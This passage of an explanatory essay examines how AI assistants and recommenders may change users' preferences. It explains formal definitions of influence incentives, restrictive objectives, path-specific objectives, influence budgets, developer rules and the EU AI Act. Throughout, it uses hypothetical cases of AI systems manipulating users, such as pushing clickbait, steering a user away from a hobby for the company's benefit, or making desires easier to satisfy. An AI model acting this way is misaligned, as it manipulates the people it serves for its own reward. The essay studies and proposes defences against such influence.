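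Asking people directly about their values can also give misleading results. Rahman and colleagues found that people's ratings of concern for others hardly changed after a conversation with a chatbot, but their scores for it fell. This happened because people had rated all the values a little higher, and the standard scoring subtracts that overall rise.

An adequate experiment would first ask people what they want, how much they want it for its own sake, and whether they would mind if their wants changed. It would then randomly assign them to an AI assistant, another daily activity or neither, because wants also change on their own. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has part of this design. For three weeks, people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked who was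 still chatting or playing. Continuing an activity after a study ends is better evidence of wanting it than a rating. The comparison with word games is useful because any daily activity can become a habit.

The researchers would also track beliefs and moods throughout, as Kirk and colleagues did. At the end they would correct any false beliefs the assistant had caused, then let people choose between the old option and the new one, with some small inconvenience involved, such as a wait. They would offer the choice again some months later. If the assistant's influence was still visible then, a changed desire would be the best explanation.

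To test whether systems learn to change desires *because* that is easier than satisfying them, researchers would also need to vary how hard the desires are to satisfy. They could train two copies of an assistant on users' ratings, one with a booking tool that works and one with a tool that often fails. They would then give both copies the same tool, to make the comparison fair, and let real people ask each copy for small things. If people using the second copy were more likely to stop wanting what they had asked for, and still didn't want it after learning that it was available, then the difficulty of satisfying users in training would explain the influence.

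Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size Ibrahim and colleagues found, each group needs roughly 390 people. For an effect of 0.034, each group needs about 13,600, although comparing people with their own earlier answers can reduce that considerably. Participants would also have to consent in advance to a study that might change what they want. That limits the study to desires they wouldn't much mind losing, and the warning could make them wary.

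## Design rules meant to keep an AI from changing the person

Designers can try to stop an assistant from changing what its user wants without waiting for such an experiment. They have proposed rules about which preferences a system should serve, how far ahead it should plan and how much it may shift a person's preferences. The rules differ on where satisfying a desire ends and tampering with it begins, and most resemble one of the philosophical tests. But an engineer first needs a definition of influence that a system can calculate.

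### What would have happened without the AI

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction, a policy under which the AI does nothing at every step. The person's standards may change under that policy too, since people change anyway. Let θ₀, θ₁ and so on be the standards she holds at successive steps. A policy π influences her if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

A policy influences a person if it changes how likely her standards are to develop in one way or another. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences her. If at least one of the best policies does not, there is no such incentive, although training might still produce one that does.

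On this definition, keeping someone the same can count as influence. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, might have come to question his unhealthy ways of thinking on his own. If the chatbot prevents this, it has influenced him, even if his outlook is the same as when he signed up.

It is often unclear what would count as inaction. For a new app, it might mean that the person never installs it. But suppose Nora has consulted her assistant every day for six years. If it went silent tomorrow, she would lose her main source of advice, and that loss would partly shape what she came to want next. If we instead imagine that she never had an assistant, we have to guess how those six years would have gone while her friends still used theirs. And if we start the comparison today, we treat everything the assistant has already done to her as part of her natural development.

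Some systems have no option to do nothing. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender must show a reader either ordinary news or clickbait. She rates clickbait more highly at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the site. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranked articles by readers' votes would probably show it by default, but they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. They still think an inaction baseline is useful for analysis, and that designers should be especially cautious where it is hard to define.

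Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences are already leading her towards addiction or violence. The AI may then need to intervene, and a rule that treats her natural development as the standard would count that against the AI.

### Four restrictive objectives

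Carroll and colleagues consider four objectives for limiting influence, three of which use the baseline. As before, R(θ, t) is the score, under standard θ, of what happens at step t.

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the standards the person would probably have had by then without the AI:

maximise Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R(θ, t)

This is a historical test, like Christman's and Mele's, because whether a preference counts depends on where it came from. The AI can't gain by giving Bob a taste for conspiracy theories, since he would not have acquired it otherwise. But the AI can still change people while serving their natural preferences. Derek's ambition to be a poet counts because he would have kept it if nobody had helped him act on it. The assistant therefore makes him a poet, and it keeps scoring his life by that ambition even though he has lost it.

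The constrained objective scores each moment by the standard the person holds at that moment, but allows only policies that leave her development as it was:

maximise Σₜ R(θₜ, t), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

A flat ban on changing the person would rule out treating a smoker at her own request, and even a truthful remark about the price of margarine if it made the listener slightly more likely to change her mind.

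The myopic objective has the AI maximise R(θₜ, t) at each step and ignore later steps. It targets motives like the one in Clara's case, where the company gained from her new preference only in later months. It doesn't help when the gain from changing someone is immediate.

The fourth objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, gives every possible self a veto. Let EU(θ, π) be the total score expected from policy π when standard θ scores every step. The policy must satisfy

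EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every standard θ that the person could come to have

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another. This rule extends the requirement that a person approve of a change before and after it happens. Piano lessons would pass if the student, both as a beginner who cares only about the exam and later as a lover of Bach, ranks them at least as high as having no lessons.

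The table shows what Carroll and colleagues say an AI would do under each objective. Everyone starts with their original standard, and the article recommender plans only one or two steps ahead.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader | Diana on the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Leave her alone |
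| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Leave her alone |

The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcomes here by recommending inaction in every case. The myopic objective protects Bob only because he hasn't yet changed. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories.

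Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations too. The rule does require the AI to act if some policy is better than doing nothing for one self and worse for none. But every self the AI *could* produce has a veto, including those it never will produce. Suppose Nora wants tea, and her assistant is persuasive enough to make her hate being given any. The Nora who hates it would rank making tea below doing nothing, so the rule forbids the assistant to make it. A more persuasive assistant could produce more such selves, so the rule would allow it to do even less.

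ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Take the man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, and who now aims for two units and drinks one. ParetoUD allows an assistant to frighten him into aiming for three units, so that he drinks two. Every self he could become ranks drinking two units at least as high as drinking one. But he still misses his target by one unit, and now he worries about it. Each self compares the two courses of events by its own standard, and the rule doesn't test whether it was good for him to acquire a more demanding standard.

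### How far ahead the system plans

Planning over a longer period can make influence worthwhile, as it did with Alice and Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person starts with one standard and can switch to only one other. She switches only if the AI takes a particular action, she can't go back, and nothing depends on chance. Suppose the AI's long-run average score per step can be higher after changing her than it could ever be without changing her. Then an objective that scores each moment by her standard at that moment will create an influence incentive if the AI plans far enough ahead. This holds even if changing her involves a very large loss, because the loss happens only once, while the gain continues for as long as the plan does. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who goes back to his old outlook when the exposure stops, but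 the arithmetic in his case is similar.

Making an AI system plan only for the short term can lead to worse results than letting it plan further ahead, as the clickbait example shows. Suppose a trusting reader scores ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but once she has seen any clickbait she scores even ordinary news at 1. A system that considers one visit will show her clickbait. One that considers three visits will compare 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 with 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and show her news, at least at first. It will switch to clickbait on the last visit of its plan, because no later visits depend on her trust. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

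A short planning horizon prevents some influence entirely, since a system can't learn in training to do anything that takes more steps than it plans for. But that rules out teaching someone a difficult idea as well as slowly wearing her down. And if a step is a whole reply, a chatbot that plans only one step ahead can still fit a good deal of persuasion into that reply.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

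Another approach sets no limit on how far ahead the system plans but gives it no credit for gains from changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this to what they call "delicate" parts of the world, where the right goal is hard to specify and which a system could easily exploit. Their main example is a person's preferences, because few designers would want to write down which preferences people ought to have.

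They represent the problem with a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. Here is a small version for the shopping assistant:

```
assistant's action ───────→ her groceries ────────→ score
        │                                             ↑
        └──── ✕ ────→ her preferences ────────────────┘
```

The assistant can raise its score by either route. The cross marks the arrow that the designer removes when calculating the score. In reality, the assistant's action still affects her preferences. But the calculation uses the preferences she would have had if the assistant had taken some default action, so

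score(action, preferences after the default)

replaces

score(action, preferences after the action)

Suppose, as at the start, that the woman values butter at 10 and margarine at 2, and that the effort of fetching butter takes 1 point off the assistant's score. Getting butter scores 9 on either calculation. Persuading her to love margarine and leaving it in the basket scores 10 on the ordinary calculation, but only 2 on the one that uses the preferences she would have had without the persuasion. On that second calculation, the assistant has a reason to go to the shop and no reason to persuade her.

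Farquhar and colleagues describe such a system as one that doesn't intend to affect the delicate part of the world. On their account, what a system intends depends on what it has an incentive to control. Susser and colleagues similarly hold that manipulation requires intention, but the incentive-based account also applies to a trained system that has no obvious intentions.

In their illustration, which doesn't involve preferences, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but somebody is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. With the new objective, the robot scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant wouldn't try to make the woman love margarine, but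 if she came to love it anyway, it would buy her some.

The designer still has to estimate what the person's preferences would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that the designer trusts, using a rule for how preferences normally develop, or holding the person's current preferences fixed. Beyond a single step, the designer can't get the quantity required for the calculation from experiments alone and has to rely on assumptions or a simulation. The doubts about the inaction baseline therefore apply here too.

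The more serious limitation is that a system can change someone even when it has no incentive to. A weather service that Clara asked for could put her off climbing just by giving accurate forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach on simulated recommenders whose users were assumed to grow more interested in whatever they were shown. Removing the credit for changed preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. But their tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random. An accurate system tends to speed up the drift because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

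Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the person's preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning unlikely to change for the worse unless something is trying to change them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. Attachment to a companion chatbot seems less stable. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, though nobody had rewarded those versions for doing so.

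Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly, to include these side effects. They count an incentive whenever every best policy changes the person, even if the change contributes nothing to the score. Their definition therefore covers the weather service if every accurate forecast would put Clara off, but it doesn't distinguish the service from an assistant that mentions rain to keep her at home. A designer has reason to care about both the effect and the motive, and needs a separate check for each.

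### Assistance games and uncertainty

In Russell's assistance games, the machine isn't given the person's goals and has to infer them from what she does. Researchers have begun to apply these games to much larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals for the person, while earlier small-scale games had around ten or fewer.

The uncertainty makes the robot cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reports that such a robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about the human's preferences, it will act to give her more options. This caution could protect Nora's love of opera, but only if the designer's model allows that she might mind losing it. If her payoff in the model depends only on what happens outside her, the robot has no reason to be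 careful with her tastes.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which the human's preferences can change from round to round. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They give the first efficient learning methods whose total reward provably approaches, over many rounds, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, under a standard assumption about what computers can do quickly.

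However, the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Nora may want tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, but nothing the assistant does on Monday can affect what she wants on Tuesday. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist optimally has fundamental limits if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

The assistant's reward in each round depends on the human's preference in that round, so its total reward is a version of the real-time reward that leads an AI to convert Bob. This does no harm while the restriction keeps the assistant from affecting her preferences. Without the restriction, the assistant would have a reason to give her preferences that were easier to satisfy, or easier to guess, since it would lose points for wrong guesses.

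### Limiting the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent all influence, which they consider impossible. Instead they would limit it. They let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. The AI may use only policies for which

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a limit at each step. They intend the first condition to restrict the total amount of change and the second its speed.

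This rule limits the degree of change. Among the philosophical tests, it most resembles the agreement to ignore insignificant changes when asking whether someone is still free. It would permit ordinary conversation, which the constrained objective would not. For example, suppose that without her assistant Clara would go on wanting to climb on 80 percent of weekends. Let the budget B be 100 points over twelve months and the monthly limit δ be 10. If the assistant lowers her figure to 70 percent in the first month and it stays there, the 10-point gap is within the monthly limit, but it adds up to 120 points over the year, which exceeds the budget. If the assistant lowers it to 72 percent instead, the total is 96 points, which is allowed.

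As written, the second condition doesn't limit speed. Δ(t) measures how far Clara is from the baseline in a given month, not how far she has moved since the month before, so the assistant could cause the whole 8-point drop in one conversation. To limit speed, the condition would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's.

Another weakness is that the rule compares *expected* preferences. Suppose someone would otherwise want to climb on 50 percent of weekends, and an AI's policy is equally likely to raise this to 90 percent or lower it to 10. The expected figure is still 50, so under the rule this counts as no influence, even though her preferences are certain to change a lot. The definition used by Carroll and colleagues would count it as influence because it compares the probabilities of all the ways her preferences might develop.

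The rule also treats small changes for the worse and for the better alike. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including one against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. They also want a system that is unsure of someone's preferences to preserve her options, including her ability to think differently later. They leave open how large the budget should be and how to measure the distance, but suggest stricter requirements for systems that are persistent, personalised or very influential.

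### Developers' rules and the European ban

Companies publish rules for their assistants in ordinary language, without baselines or budgets. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. This resembles Colburn's test, which counts influence as covert if it would stop working once the person knew about it. The constitution's test would catch an assistant that mentioned the rain to save its company money, provided the assistant recognised that motive.

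OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a similar document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". It also wants them to try to understand a user's goals and give critical feedback where appropriate. The rule against steering with an agenda depends on whose purpose the influence serves, so it addresses the conflict of interest in Clara's case more directly than a test of whether she was deceived would.

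Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can override within limits set by OpenAI. Such a default would protect Clara only where those limits prevent the company that built her assistant from switching it off. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the document.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise this way of writing rules. They think that values written as plain text, including those in the Model Spec, lack the structure needed for reliable moral reasoning, so developers must keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. They prefer a representation of values that can distinguish someone who has reconsidered what matters, and would endorse the change on reflection, from someone who has drifted under pressure or manipulation. They concede that their alternative is still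 mostly theoretical. A model can, however, apply written rules to a conversation without first measuring what its user would otherwise have wanted.

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

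The ban compares what people decide with what they would otherwise have decided, which is an inaction baseline in legal form. A court would only have to apply it to a particular decision, which is easier than working out how someone's preferences would have developed over several years. But the ban covers a change in what someone wants only if it leads to a harmful decision. It would not cover a companion chatbot that made its user want its company if no significant harm was likely to follow.

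The ban probably wouldn't help Clara. Her assistant told her the truth, and a court might not consider giving up a hobby significant harm. The sick Alice has a stronger case, because her diet could seriously damage her health. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, her lawyers wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to harm her. But they would have to show that soothing her was a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that it impaired her ability to make an informed decision. That would be difficult if she understood the risks throughout and had only stopped minding them.

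The recitals also exempt lawful medical treatment that follows proper standards, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent. A smoker could therefore still ask an AI therapist to help her lose her craving.
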